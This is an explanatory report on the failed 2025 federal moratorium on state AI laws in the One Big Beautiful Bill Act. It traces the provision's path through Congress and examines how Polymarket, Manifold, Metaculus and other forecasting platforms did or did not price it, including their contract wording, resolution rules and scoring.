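# Polymarket and the federal moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 reconciliation bill

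## The moratorium's path through Congress

The moratorium on state AI laws was a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1), the tax and spending bill that Republicans took through the US Congress in the spring and summer of 2025. The version that the House of Representatives passed in May would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and President Donald Trump signed the bill three days later.

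*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (Nguyen, The Verge, July 2025) traces the moratorium proposal to the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank that put it forward in 2024. Supporters wanted to give Congress time to write one national set of rules and to spare companies fifty different ones in the meantime. Opponents replied that Congress had a poor record of passing such rules, so a pause on state law would in practice mean no law. The law firm Goodwin (2025) put the number of AI bills then moving through state legislatures at more than 1,000.

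Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events, listed contracts on the bill, but no contract on the moratorium itself has come to light. In a yes-or-no contract on the moratorium, a YES share would pay $1 if the provision was in the bill the President signed and nothing if it was not. At a hypothetical price of 20 cents, a buyer would make 80 cents if right and lose 20 cents if wrong. For a buyer who puts the chance at p, the expected profit is p × $1 − $0.20, which is zero at p = 0.20. Buying YES therefore makes sense only for people who think the chance is above 20%, while people who think it is lower do better buying NO. Their trades move the price towards a level where the two sides balance, so traders read 20 cents as a probability of about 20%. This reading is rough because fees and thin trading can distort the price.

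A contract also needs written rules for deciding whether the answer was YES or NO, a step called resolution. Between May and the end of June, the moratorium changed from a flat ban to a condition on federal money, and then from ten years to five. A contract written in May about a "ten-year ban" could therefore have resolved NO even if the five-year version had become law.

### The House text and the Senate's rules

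The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text for the reconciliation bill late on Sunday 11 May. Its central clause, reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025), provided that "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" aimed at "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The ban would have lasted ten years from the day the bill became law. Because the clause barred enforcement, it would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones.

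Republicans put the clause in this bill because it was moving through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that has no budgetary effect, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other policy. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is sound, and overriding a sound objection takes 60 votes.

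The Byrd rule can block an amendment even when a majority of senators vote to waive it. On the same night as the moratorium vote, the Senate considered an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut off federal Medicaid money for people without verified citizenship or immigration status. The amendment fell, although 53 senators voted to waive the rule for it and 47 voted against, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

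To become law, the moratorium had to satisfy the parliamentarian, survive any attempt to strike it on the Senate floor, pass the House again as part of the Senate's amended bill, and get the President's signature. Its chance of enactment was the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier steps. In May the Byrd rule looked like the hardest step, since a ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*, published before the committee had debated the text, said the language was unlikely to meet the Senate's test.

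### From committee to the Senate floor

The committee approved the text by 29 votes to 24 at its meeting on the bill, which opened on 13 May. Outsiders could learn little from the vote except that House Republicans were willing to support the provision, because the doubts were about the Senate. *House Republicans include a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI*, a Financial Express reprint of an Associated Press story of 16 May, said the clause faced "long odds" there.

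On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House passes 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*). By then the drafters had narrowed the moratorium a little. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes new wording that limited it to AI systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties.

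House passage was weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on a bill of more than 900 pages that also covered taxes, Medicaid and immigration. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on X that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium included. The House had passed the bill by one vote in May, so her threat deserved some attention.

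Two days later the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a rewrite designed to get past the Byrd rule. It replaced the flat ban with a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet access in poorly served areas. The bill would add $500 million to the programme, and states that wanted a share could not enforce their AI laws for ten years. Tying the provision to spending gave it a budgetary effect, which improved its odds with the parliamentarian.

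Tying the moratorium to broadband funding also created new opponents. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* warned that a state accepting any of the new money would risk its entire share of the existing $42.5 billion programme. This gave rural-state senators with no strong view on AI a reason to care about the provision. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that the broadband link "backfired", because advocacy groups seized on the threat to the larger fund and brought the provision more scrutiny from the parliamentarian.

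The administration sent mixed signals during June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly supported the moratorium, while Vice President J.D. Vance voiced doubt about it. Trump never took a specific public position, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Forecasters had reason to be cautious, because Republican senators who disliked the provision could still oppose it without defying the President.

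On the weekend of 21 and 22 June, the parliamentarian decided that the rewritten provision satisfied the Byrd rule and could stay in the bill. Tech Policy Press dates the decision to the Saturday and the law firm Mintz (2025) to the Sunday. The decision should have raised an outsider's estimate of the moratorium's chances more than any other event before the final week, because it removed the obstacle behind most of the early scepticism. It also meant that opponents would need a majority to remove the provision, instead of supporters needing 60 votes to keep it.

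On 26 June, Mintz called the provision's fate uncertain and named Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri as Republican opponents, with Hawley planning an amendment to remove it. The drafters also revised the broadband language. According to Goodwin, the revision made clear that only the new $500 million depended on a state's compliance.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that Republican governors and prominent Republican state senators came out against the moratorium on Friday 27 June and over the weekend. Nguyen and Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* both put the number of governors at 17. According to Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, a majority of the party's governors signed a letter opposing the moratorium, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Democratic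 opposition had given forecasters almost no information, because Democrats were going to vote against the bill anyway. Only Republican votes could change the result, and the letter gave Republican senators political cover at home.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn, until then the provision's loudest Republican critic, agreed with Cruz on a version lasting five years. Axios (2025) reported that it exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image and likeness. The second exemption mattered in Tennessee, where the ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. The opponents appeared to have lost their leader and a vote they needed. Transformer's writer, who sympathised with them, asked on Monday why the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight".

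### Monday 30 June

The text of the compromise protected the exempted state laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A child-safety law that imposed costly requirements on a chatbot company might fail that test, and a court would have to decide. Transformer reports that LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis making this point on Sunday night and that advocacy groups took it to the Senate leadership the next day. IAPP's *A view from DC* credits a letter from 130 organisations that made the same point, and says Blackburn abandoned the compromise when Cruz would not drop the clause.

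The text printed in the Congressional Record (2025) attached the five-year pause to the new $500 million. But it also allowed the Commerce Department to take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that had accepted some of the new money and then broken the pause. That phrase was not expressly limited to the new money, so it was still unclear whether a state could lose other grant funds too.

Nguyen's article gives the fullest account of the day. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and asked for an hour of Bannon's show to attack the deal. The moratorium seemed to have enough votes to survive at that point. By 2 p.m. Republican lobbyists were hearing that Blackburn might try to strike it. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn had changed sides. A Republican aide denied this, but Blackburn confirmed it at about 8.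 An hour later she filed an amendment to delete the whole provision, with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, as cosponsor.

Bannon and Davis claimed credit, and Republican staffers and lobbyists also credited them. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. The legal objection seems at least as good an explanation, since it concerned the state laws she had bargained to protect.

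After Blackburn's reversal, a forecaster had reason to think the moratorium less likely to pass than before Sunday's news, because the Senate was already voting on amendments and Cruz had only hours to find a replacement. Cruz called up the two senators' five-year compromise as amendment 2602 and then withdrew it, so the Senate never held a recorded vote on it. Sometime after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

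That settled the question in practice. The Senate passed the bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on 4 July. Because the signed bill did not include the moratorium, a contract on the moratorium would have resolved NO.

### How close it came

Despite the 99-to-1 vote to strip the moratorium, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, calls the outcome "a really close win" for its opponents. In a comment quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he says the Republican leadership arranged the vote to reunite the party before final passage, after Blackburn's reversal had thrown it into disorder. He says the plan was a 100-to-0 vote, which nobody would mistake for a real count, but Tillis's vote prevented it.

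Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, first thought that support had collapsed because no senator wanted to be on record for the moratorium once it was clearly losing. This is usually called a preference cascade, in which people who have kept their doubts to themselves speak up once enough others do. After reading Chilson, Mowshowitz accepted that the final tally was staged but still thought that a smaller cascade had come first and had led the leadership to call a unanimous vote.

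Cruz's behaviour is the best evidence that the vote total does not measure senators' opinions of the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien report that Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stood by it, and blamed its defeat on opponents ranging from China to the governor of California. Cruz then voted to strike the provision. Since he voted against a provision he had written and still defended, the other Republican votes to strike are poor evidence of what those senators wanted. The leadership also had a motive to show unity, because the bill was about to pass by a single vote. The roll calls on either side of this one, on a drug-price amendment and on wind and solar tax credits, both split 47 to 53. Tillis's lone no vote also fits this reading. Mowshowitz attributes it to a habit of opposing every amendment, and the Congressional Record shows that Tillis voted against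 the four amendments that went to a roll call just before.

A better measure is the number of senators who had declared their positions before the vote. The 47 senators on the Democratic side would, by every account, vote to strike the moratorium. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had both spoken against it, and Blackburn brought the total to 50. Opponents still needed a fourth Republican, because an amendment fails on a tie; the Daily Digest lists three that did so during the same session. Susan Collins of Maine became the fourth on Monday evening when she signed on to Blackburn's amendment, a step Nguyen describes as a shock. The Congressional Record (2025) also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a late cosponsor, but its entry covers the whole overnight session and gives no hour, so Murkowski may have joined after the result was no longer in doubt.

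Based on declared positions, the real count was 51 or 52 senators for striking the moratorium and 48 or 49 for keeping it. This supports Chilson's view that the margin was narrow. It also gives some support to Mowshowitz's account of a smaller cascade, but the only documented defections before the leadership gave way are those of Blackburn, Collins and perhaps Murkowski. Davis said at the time that more than three Republicans had turned, but Davis was running the campaign to turn them and so was not a neutral source.

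Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily is harder to accept. If Collins and Murkowski would have voted to strike the moratorium regardless of what Blackburn did, then they, Hawley, Paul and the Democrats had the 51 votes to remove it even with the deal intact. If the two senators moved only because Blackburn had, the moratorium would probably have survived. Accounts of that night don't include either senator's reasons, so it is unclear whether keeping Blackburn's support would have saved it.

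Trump's position was the other unknown. Cruz said the President had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Davis was urging the White House to stay out, and *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, reports that he texted Trump directly to advise neutrality. A rumour spread that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but none came, and by Nguyen's account the remaining Republicans gave up about three hours later. A public endorsement on Monday afternoon might have kept Collins's support or won back Blackburn's. Traders could not have confidently predicted Trump's silence from public information.

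If the moratorium had survived the Senate, it would still have faced a second House vote, and Greene had promised to oppose the bill if the moratorium was still in it. The House eventually passed the bill 218 to 214. With one defection it would still have passed, 217 to 215, but a second would have produced a tie, and a tied bill fails in the House.

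## Polymarket's contracts on the bill and what their prices show

Eight web searches found no Polymarket contract on the moratorium and no post or news story quoting a price for one. Copies of Polymarket's data on three outside sites include more than twenty contracts on the reconciliation bill, but none on state AI laws. Polymarket's own site was inaccessible, so the searches may have missed a small contract. There is therefore no known Polymarket price to compare with House passage, the Senate rewrite, the parliamentarian's decision, or the Blackburn–Cruz deal and its collapse.

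A contract on the moratorium would most likely have appeared in a group of markets on the contents of the bill. Accrue's *What will be in the next reconciliation bill?*, an archived copy of that group, lists six contracts, none of them about the moratorium. Four were about cutting the tax on Social Security benefits, ending the tax on tips, raising the debt ceiling and ending tax credits for electric vehicles. The other two shared a title and were about extending an income tax cut for high earners.

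Outside the group of six, Polymarket listed a separate contract, copied in Accrue's *Will Big Beautiful Bill cap gambling loss deductions?*, on whether the law would limit the gambling losses that people can deduct from their taxable income. An obscure provision could therefore get its own market, at least when it mattered to people who bet. A contract on the moratorium would have fitted easily with what Polymarket was already doing. It could also have been listed outside the group, so the group alone is not enough to determine whether Polymarket had one.

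### The contracts on the bill

The table below covers the contracts on what the bill would contain and the most active contracts on when it would pass. Struct, a site that records individual Polymarket trades, also counts the traders in each contract. A dash means no figure was found.

| Contract | Result | Volume, Accrue | Volume, Struct | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts tax on Social Security benefits | NO | $235,000 | $246,000 | 68 |
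| Ends tax on tips | YES | $40,000 | $65,000 | 134 |
| Raises the debt ceiling | YES | $14,000 | $21,100 | – |
| Ends electric-vehicle credits | YES | $13,000 | – | – |
| "High earners" (two contracts) | YES, both | $12,000 and $7,000 | $16,000 for one | 81 for that one |
| Caps gambling-loss deductions | YES | $40,000 | $72,000 | 152 |
| Bill passed by 30 June | NO | $372,000 | $472,000 | 1,672 |
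| Bill passed by 3 July | YES | $404,000 | – | – |
| Bill passed by 4 July | YES | $278,000 | – | – |
| Bill passed by 31 July | YES | $334,000 | – | – |

The two sites report different volumes for the same contracts. Struct's figure is about 5% higher for Social Security, 27% higher for passage by 30 June and 80% higher for gambling losses. Because the gap varies, it can't be explained by one site counting every trade twice. One site may count each share at its $1 face value and the other at the price paid, which would make the gap depend on the share price. By either site's figures, most of the contracts on individual provisions drew tens of thousands of dollars or less.

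That is small by Polymarket's standards. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and the first half of March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. Political markets made up 4% of these markets and 36% of the volume, which works out to an average of about $1.1 million per market. A few very large election markets raise that average, but even the Social Security contract reached only about a fifth of it.

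For the six contracts on the bill's contents, Accrue's copy gives the final price and the change over the last recorded day. The tips contract rose 6.8 cents to 100, the Social Security contract fell 1.6 cents to zero, and the other four rose by less than a cent. By then traders could read the bill, and little was uncertain except whether Trump would sign it and how Polymarket would apply its rules. The prices therefore provide almost no evidence of whether traders had foreseen the bill's contents in May or June.

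Polymarket also listed contracts on how members of Congress would vote. One was on whether Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, would support the bill. Struct records 45 traders and $18,000 in volume for it. The contract's rules referred to the Senate's vote on final passage, so votes on amendments, including Blackburn's, did not count.

### Why the AI safety contract is no substitute

One Polymarket contract did concern federal AI law. "U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?" needed a bill signed by the end of the year with at least one of four kinds of provision, according to the rules that Struct reproduces:

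- a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems
- limits on how developers train them
- limits on what they may be used for
- a requirement for human oversight

The moratorium contained none of these, because it restricted states rather than AI companies. If Congress had enacted the moratorium and passed no other AI law that year, the contract would still have resolved NO. The contract did resolve NO, according to Polymarket's closed-market data in Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*.

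Subtracting the YES price from 100 also doesn't give the probability that Congress would pass the moratorium. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents, the remaining 95% would cover both the case in which Congress passed the moratorium and the case in which it passed nothing on AI at all.

The contract attracted 499 traders by Struct's count, more than any of the provision contracts for which Struct gives a number, although it stayed open until December. Its volume was $110,000 according to Struct and $128,900 according to Orrery. Lack of interest in AI policy is therefore a weak explanation for the missing moratorium contract. Polymarket listed a similar AI safety contract for 2026, which was priced at 30 cents in May of that year, according to Orrery.

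A search for "AI moratorium" on Polymarket can also lead to the wrong market. The contract in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* is about laws that suspend approvals for new AI data centres anywhere in the United States. Such a moratorium would restrict the AI industry, while the 2025 proposal would have shielded it from state regulation.

### What the price of the whole bill can say

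Polymarket's busiest contracts on the bill were about when it would pass. Accrue's *Will reconciliation bill be passed by July 3?* is one of eight contracts with different deadlines and a combined volume of $1.7 million. Each would resolve YES if both chambers passed a bill through the reconciliation process by its deadline, whether or not the President had signed it. The House gave its final approval on 3 July, so the contracts for 30 June and 2 July resolved NO and those for 3 July and later dates resolved YES.

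Polymarket also split the same question into date ranges. The contract for passage before July drew 190 traders and resolved NO, while the winning range, 1 to 6 July, drew 173, according to Struct. Other contracts covered the date of Trump's signature. The one on signing by 4 July had 116 traders and $71,000 in volume, according to Struct.

These prices put a ceiling on the moratorium's chance. The moratorium could become law through this bill only if the bill itself passed, so its chance could not be higher than the bill's:

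P(moratorium enacted) = P(bill enacted) × P(moratorium in the bill, if enacted)

In a hypothetical case, the bill has a 90% chance of becoming law and, if it does, a 30% chance of including the moratorium. The moratorium's overall chance of becoming law is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or 27%. If the 30% were 5% instead, the overall chance would be 4.5%, and if it were 95%, the overall chance would be 85.5%. A trader who saw only the bill's price could not tell these cases apart.

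The tips contract paid out only if Trump signed a reconciliation bill that contained the tips provision, so its price combined the chance of a signed bill with the chance that the bill would include the provision. A similar contract on the moratorium would have let readers calculate the chance that a signed bill would include the moratorium. In the invented example, that contract would have cost 27 cents. Dividing 27 cents by the bill contract's 90 cents gives the 30%, provided that both contracts had the same deadline and required a signature.

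Deadlines also weaken the ceiling. A price for passage by 4 July limits only the chance that Congress passes the moratorium by then, and the bill could have passed later with the moratorium still in it. Contracts with later deadlines are better for this purpose. Accrue's *Will reconciliation bill be passed by July 31?* lists leading traders who held YES at prices between 68 and 95 cents, apparently what they had paid, but gives no dates. Even a price of 68 cents is compatible with any chance for the moratorium from zero to 68%.

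The clearest surviving prices are from the day before each contract settled. The 3 July contract rose 60.9 cents to reach 100, so it had stood at about 39 cents a day earlier. The same subtraction gives 61 cents for passage by 4 July (Accrue's *Will reconciliation bill be passed by July 4?*), about 89 cents for passage by 31 July, and about 71 cents for the 1 to 6 July range (Orrery's *The market moved*). If all four changes cover the day before the House vote, traders on 2 July thought the bill would very probably pass that month but doubted that the House would finish the next day. The Senate had already removed the moratorium by then, so none of these prices measures the moratorium's chances.

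Even in June, changes in the bill's price would have been hard to interpret as a sign of the moratorium's prospects. Greene had threatened to vote against the bill if the moratorium stayed in, so news that the Senate might drop the moratorium could have raised the bill's chance of passing. The bill's price, which set a ceiling on the moratorium's chance of becoming law, would then have risen while that chance fell.

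### How Polymarket decides who won

Polymarket settles its contracts through UMA, a blockchain project that runs what it calls an optimistic oracle. Someone proposes a YES or NO answer and puts up money as a bond. If nobody challenges the answer within a short period, it stands. If someone does and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote on the answer, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

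Most contracts are settled without a vote, but an ambiguous question can require one. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform before the end of that year. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as going "live". The dispute went to a blockchain vote in December.

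The outcomes of contracts on the reconciliation bill depended heavily on their wording. On the day the Senate passed the bill, the White House's *Senate Democrats Just Voted Against Lower Taxes, Higher Pay, National Security* (2025) listed "No Tax on Social Security" among its benefits. The Social Security contract nevertheless resolved NO because its rules, according to Struct, required a bill that "explicitly eliminates or cuts federal taxes on Social Security benefits". The law gave people aged 65 and over a new deduction but left the tax on benefits in place.

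Contract titles could also mislead. In Struct's copy, one of the two "high earners" contracts is about raising or removing the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. Another contract, on whether 215 or 216 House members would vote for the bill, referred to the "first final passage vote". The House had passed its own version in May with exactly 215 votes, but late trades in Struct's record priced NO at 99.9 cents. Traders evidently understood the contract to mean the July vote, in which 218 members voted yes.

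A moratorium contract would have been at least as hard to write. If the version tied to broadband money had become law and the contract had asked whether the bill would "ban state AI regulation", NO holders could have argued that a condition on funding is not a ban. YES holders could have replied that the condition was the moratorium, and UMA's token holders might have had to settle the dispute by vote. Until then, the price would have reflected traders' guesses about that vote as well as their forecasts about Congress.

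### Who could trade, and how few it takes to move a price

Americans could not lawfully trade on Polymarket's main site in mid-2025, so the rules excluded most of the people who follow Congress for a living. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of derivatives, fined the company in January 2022 for running an unregistered market, and Polymarket then blocked US users. Its regulated American venue opened to testers only in November 2025, four months after the bill became law. Some Americans may have evaded the block by disguising their location, so the traders' nationalities are uncertain.

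A price is less reliable when few people trade. Suppose YES last sold for 20 cents, and sellers are offering 100 shares at 22 cents and another 100 at 30. Someone who buys all 200 pays $52 and raises the latest price to 30 cents, even though nothing has happened in Congress. A trader who still believes the chance is 20% could sell 100 shares at 30 cents, but the expected profit is only $10, which is too little to get most people to study the Byrd rule.

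A contract can have high volume but reflect few independent opinions. The Social Security contract had the highest volume of the six, yet Struct records only 344 trades by 68 traders, an average of about $715 a trade. The contract on passage by 30 June had 8,778 trades by 1,672 traders, at about $54 a trade. One person can move a price more easily when fewer people are trading.

Trading can be concentrated even in larger markets. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined contracts on the 2026 congressional elections and found that 1% of wallets, the accounts that hold traders' funds, accounted for 68% of the volume. On Polymarket, ten wallets accounted for 17% of the volume on congressional races. These figures come from election markets a year later, so they do not apply directly to a bill in 2025, but a single large account can dominate trading more easily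 in a contract with a few dozen traders.

Some of the best-informed people worked in the Senate. On 30 June, an aide who knew that Blackburn was about to abandon the deal could have sold YES shares in a moratorium contract before the news became public. The sale would have made the price more accurate, at the expense of whoever bought the shares. At the time, the Senate had no rule of its own against trading on prediction markets. It adopted one, effective immediately, by a unanimous voice vote on 30 April 2026 (Jalonick, 2026, *A ‘no-brainer’: Senate unanimously bans members and staff from using prediction markets*). The original text covered senators, and an amendment from Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, extended it to their staff.

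## How other forecasters judged the same question

Only two forecasts from outside Polymarket that can be dated to before the Senate vote have come to light. Both come from Sentinel, a group of forecasters that publishes a weekly review of global risks. On 19 May 2025, three days before the House passed the bill, *US credit rating downgraded, $1T in Gulf state investments in the US* (NunoSempere, 2025) gave the group's estimate of a 28% chance (range 25% to 30%) that the United States would pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by the end of the year. About six weeks later, Sentinel's *Iran ceasefire holding, AI regulation moratorium watered down, US executive power unhobbled* (2025) gave a 63% chance (range 50% to 85%) that some form of moratorium would pass in the budget bill. That review has no date, but it covers events of 30 June and does not mention Blackburn's reversal that evening.

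Part of the rise between the two numbers comes from a looser definition, since a five-year pause tied to broadband money would have satisfied the June wording but not the May wording. The rest probably comes from the parliamentarian's decision to let the provision stay in the bill.

Few people had expected that decision. In early June, Sentinel's *Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles, Russia intensified conventional attacks* (2025) said the provision was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule, though Congress could bring it back in other legislation. On 19 June CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the ban looked doomed in the Senate. Some of its researchers had argued against the moratorium, but people with no such stake agreed. Obsolete reports that even after Cruz had rewritten the provision, Vance and John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas,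 both predicted that it would come out. Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a Senate aide and was now lobbying against the moratorium, said the ruling shocked him. A forecast of 10% or 20% in early June would have matched informed opinion.

After the ruling, the remaining uncertainty was about what would happen on the Senate floor. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a legal analysis dated 23 June, still described passage as in doubt. Obsolete reported that two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had concerns about the provision, which suggested that opponents might find the four Republican votes they needed. But opponents also feared that John Thune, the majority leader, would restore the provision in a "wraparound" amendment, a closing package of the majority's priorities that often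 passes on party lines. A forecaster therefore had to estimate both the chance that an amendment to strike the moratorium would pass and the chance that the leadership would let the result stand.

One reader of Sentinel's late-June review tried to estimate the first of these from past cases. The reader put the share of amendments that pass during a "vote-a-rama", the long run of votes before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill, at 8% to 25% depending on the year, but thought Blackburn's amendment had better odds than most because Democrats might be united and Republicans divided. That adjustment was sensible, since many vote-a-rama amendments come from the minority party and have no support on the other side, while this one came from a Republican.

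### Platforms with no dated forecasts

Manifold, where traders stake a site currency called mana, had at least two markets on the moratorium. One of them, *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), had 61 traders and a volume of 120,000 mana, and resolved NO on 16 July. No price from before the vote has been found for this market, but some of the traders' comments have.

One trader, who had bought 400 mana of NO, argued that YES buyers did not appreciate that overruling the parliamentarian would in effect mean ending the filibuster. Another replied that Republicans were more likely to win over enough Democrats, though that was unlikely too. Neither considered that Cruz might rewrite the provision until it satisfied the Byrd rule. The NO buyer won the bet, but by more than a week before the vote, the Senate no longer needed to overrule the parliamentarian to pass the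 provision.

The second market, Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), drew 100 traders and 47,000 mana. Its surviving price of 1% dates from after its creator closed the market on 1 July, by which time the Senate had voted.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, opened its question on 6 June, 25 days before the Senate voted. *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows an undated crowd forecast of 3%, unchanged over the previous month. Because the question had been open for less than a month at the time of the vote, this suggests that the figure is from well after it. By then, 3% would have been the chance of a second reconciliation bill with a moratorium before the end of the year.

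Metaculus, another forecasting site, opened its question on 30 June, the day before the Senate voted to remove the moratorium. *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) had 19 forecasters and shows an undated probability of 0.1%. Metaculus also gives a "spot score", which grades the forecast at one chosen moment. For this question that moment was on 4 July, three days after the vote, so even a good spot score would not show foresight.

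Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange where Americans could legally trade, has no known contract on the moratorium. Its closest contract, copied in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, covers a federal law that restricts AI products, for example by banning their creation or limiting how developers train them. It was priced at 32% on an unknown date. Like Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill, it concerns limits on AI companies, so a law that only stopped states from regulating AI would not seem to qualify.

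### One law, several answers

Even a full set of dated prices would need careful reading, because the platforms had different rules. The table shows how much this matters in a hypothetical case where the five-year Blackburn–Cruz text had become law on 4 July.

| Question | What had to happen for YES | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | The Senate passes a reconciliation bill with a moratorium of any length; a condition on federal funding counts | YES |
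| Metaculus | The signed bill contains a moratorium of at least five years | YES |
| Manifold, by 14 July | "This provision", which the rules describe as a ten-year ban, becomes law | Unclear |
| Manifold, ten-year | The bill passes with the ten-year moratorium, or with a penalty harsh enough to act as one | NO, or cancelled |

One trader in Manifold's 14 July market, who had sold 1,646 mana of YES, asked whether the current version of the provision would count. Selling made sense for anyone who expected Congress to pass that version but doubted that the market would then resolve YES.

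The creator of the ten-year market had to decide how large a penalty would amount to a ban. The market's page records the rulings in AI-written summaries. On 16 June the creator decided that a penalty would count if it was so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI, but not if it merely discouraged regulation. On 27 June the creator added that a penalty of $500 million or less per state would mean NO, while $40 billion per state could mean YES but would need more investigation.

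These amounts look like national totals mistaken for amounts per state. Divided evenly among 50 states, the $500 million in new broadband money comes to $10 million each and the existing $42.5 billion fund to $850 million each. If a state that broke the pause could lose only its new money, the penalty was far below the creator's lower limit. If it could lose its share of the whole fund, the average penalty fell between the two limits, a range the creator had not ruled on. The creator said a sufficiently ambiguous outcome would probably resolve N/A, which cancels the trades. Whatever the penalty, the five-year text failed the market's explicit requirement of ten years.

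Rules like these can pull prices far apart among people who agree completely about Congress. Suppose that on 30 June everyone accepted the following invented numbers:

- The Senate has a 60% chance of passing the bill with some moratorium in it.
- If it does, the moratorium has a 90% chance of becoming law.
- If the moratorium becomes law, it has a 90% chance of lasting five years and a 10% chance of lasting ten.

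The right forecast is then 60% on Good Judgment Open, because its question ended with the Senate, and 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% on Metaculus. In Manifold's ten-year market it is 0.54 × 0.1, or about 5%, even if the creator accepted every ten-year version as a ban. A reader who compared only these percentages would conclude that Manifold's traders were far more sceptical about the Senate, although all three groups held the same view of it.

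A later market shows that two people can also read the same text in opposite ways. After the Senate vote, another user created Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation be in* (2025), which covers any moratorium before 2030, and wrote that the final version of the 2025 proposal would have counted as YES. Yet under the market's rules, a condition on funding counts only if it covers more than $10 billion for a majority of states. The five-year text meets that test only if states risked losing the whole broadband fund rather than just the new $500 million, and the drafters never fully settled which was at risk.

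### Why one result cannot rank the forecasters

The Brier score, the usual way to grade a probability forecast, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. A lower score is better. The moratorium did not become law, so a forecast of 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01, 30% scores 0.09 and 50% scores 0.25.

By this measure, Sentinel's forecasters did worse as they learned more. Their 28% forecast in May scores 0.08, and their 63% forecast on the eve of the vote scores 0.40. But the parliamentarian's ruling between the two forecasts had improved the moratorium's chances, so ignoring it would have been a mistake, even though doing so would have led to a better score.

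If an event's true chance is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the same for everyone. The second is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so over many questions forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Over a single question, luck can easily reverse the ranking. If the moratorium's true chance was 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 10% has one of 0.25. The 10% forecaster is off by 20 percentage points but still gets the better score if the answer is NO, which has a 70% chance of happening.

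The NO outcome is only slight evidence for the lower number. It had a 90% chance of happening if the 10% forecast was right and a 70% chance if the 30% forecast was right, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now put about 56% on the 10% figure (0.9 ÷ 1.6). It would take roughly 80 independent questions of this kind before the better forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. The 99-to-1 vote doesn't strengthen the case for the low forecasts, since the leadership appears to have staged the margin after the real contest was over.

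### What is known about the markets' accuracy

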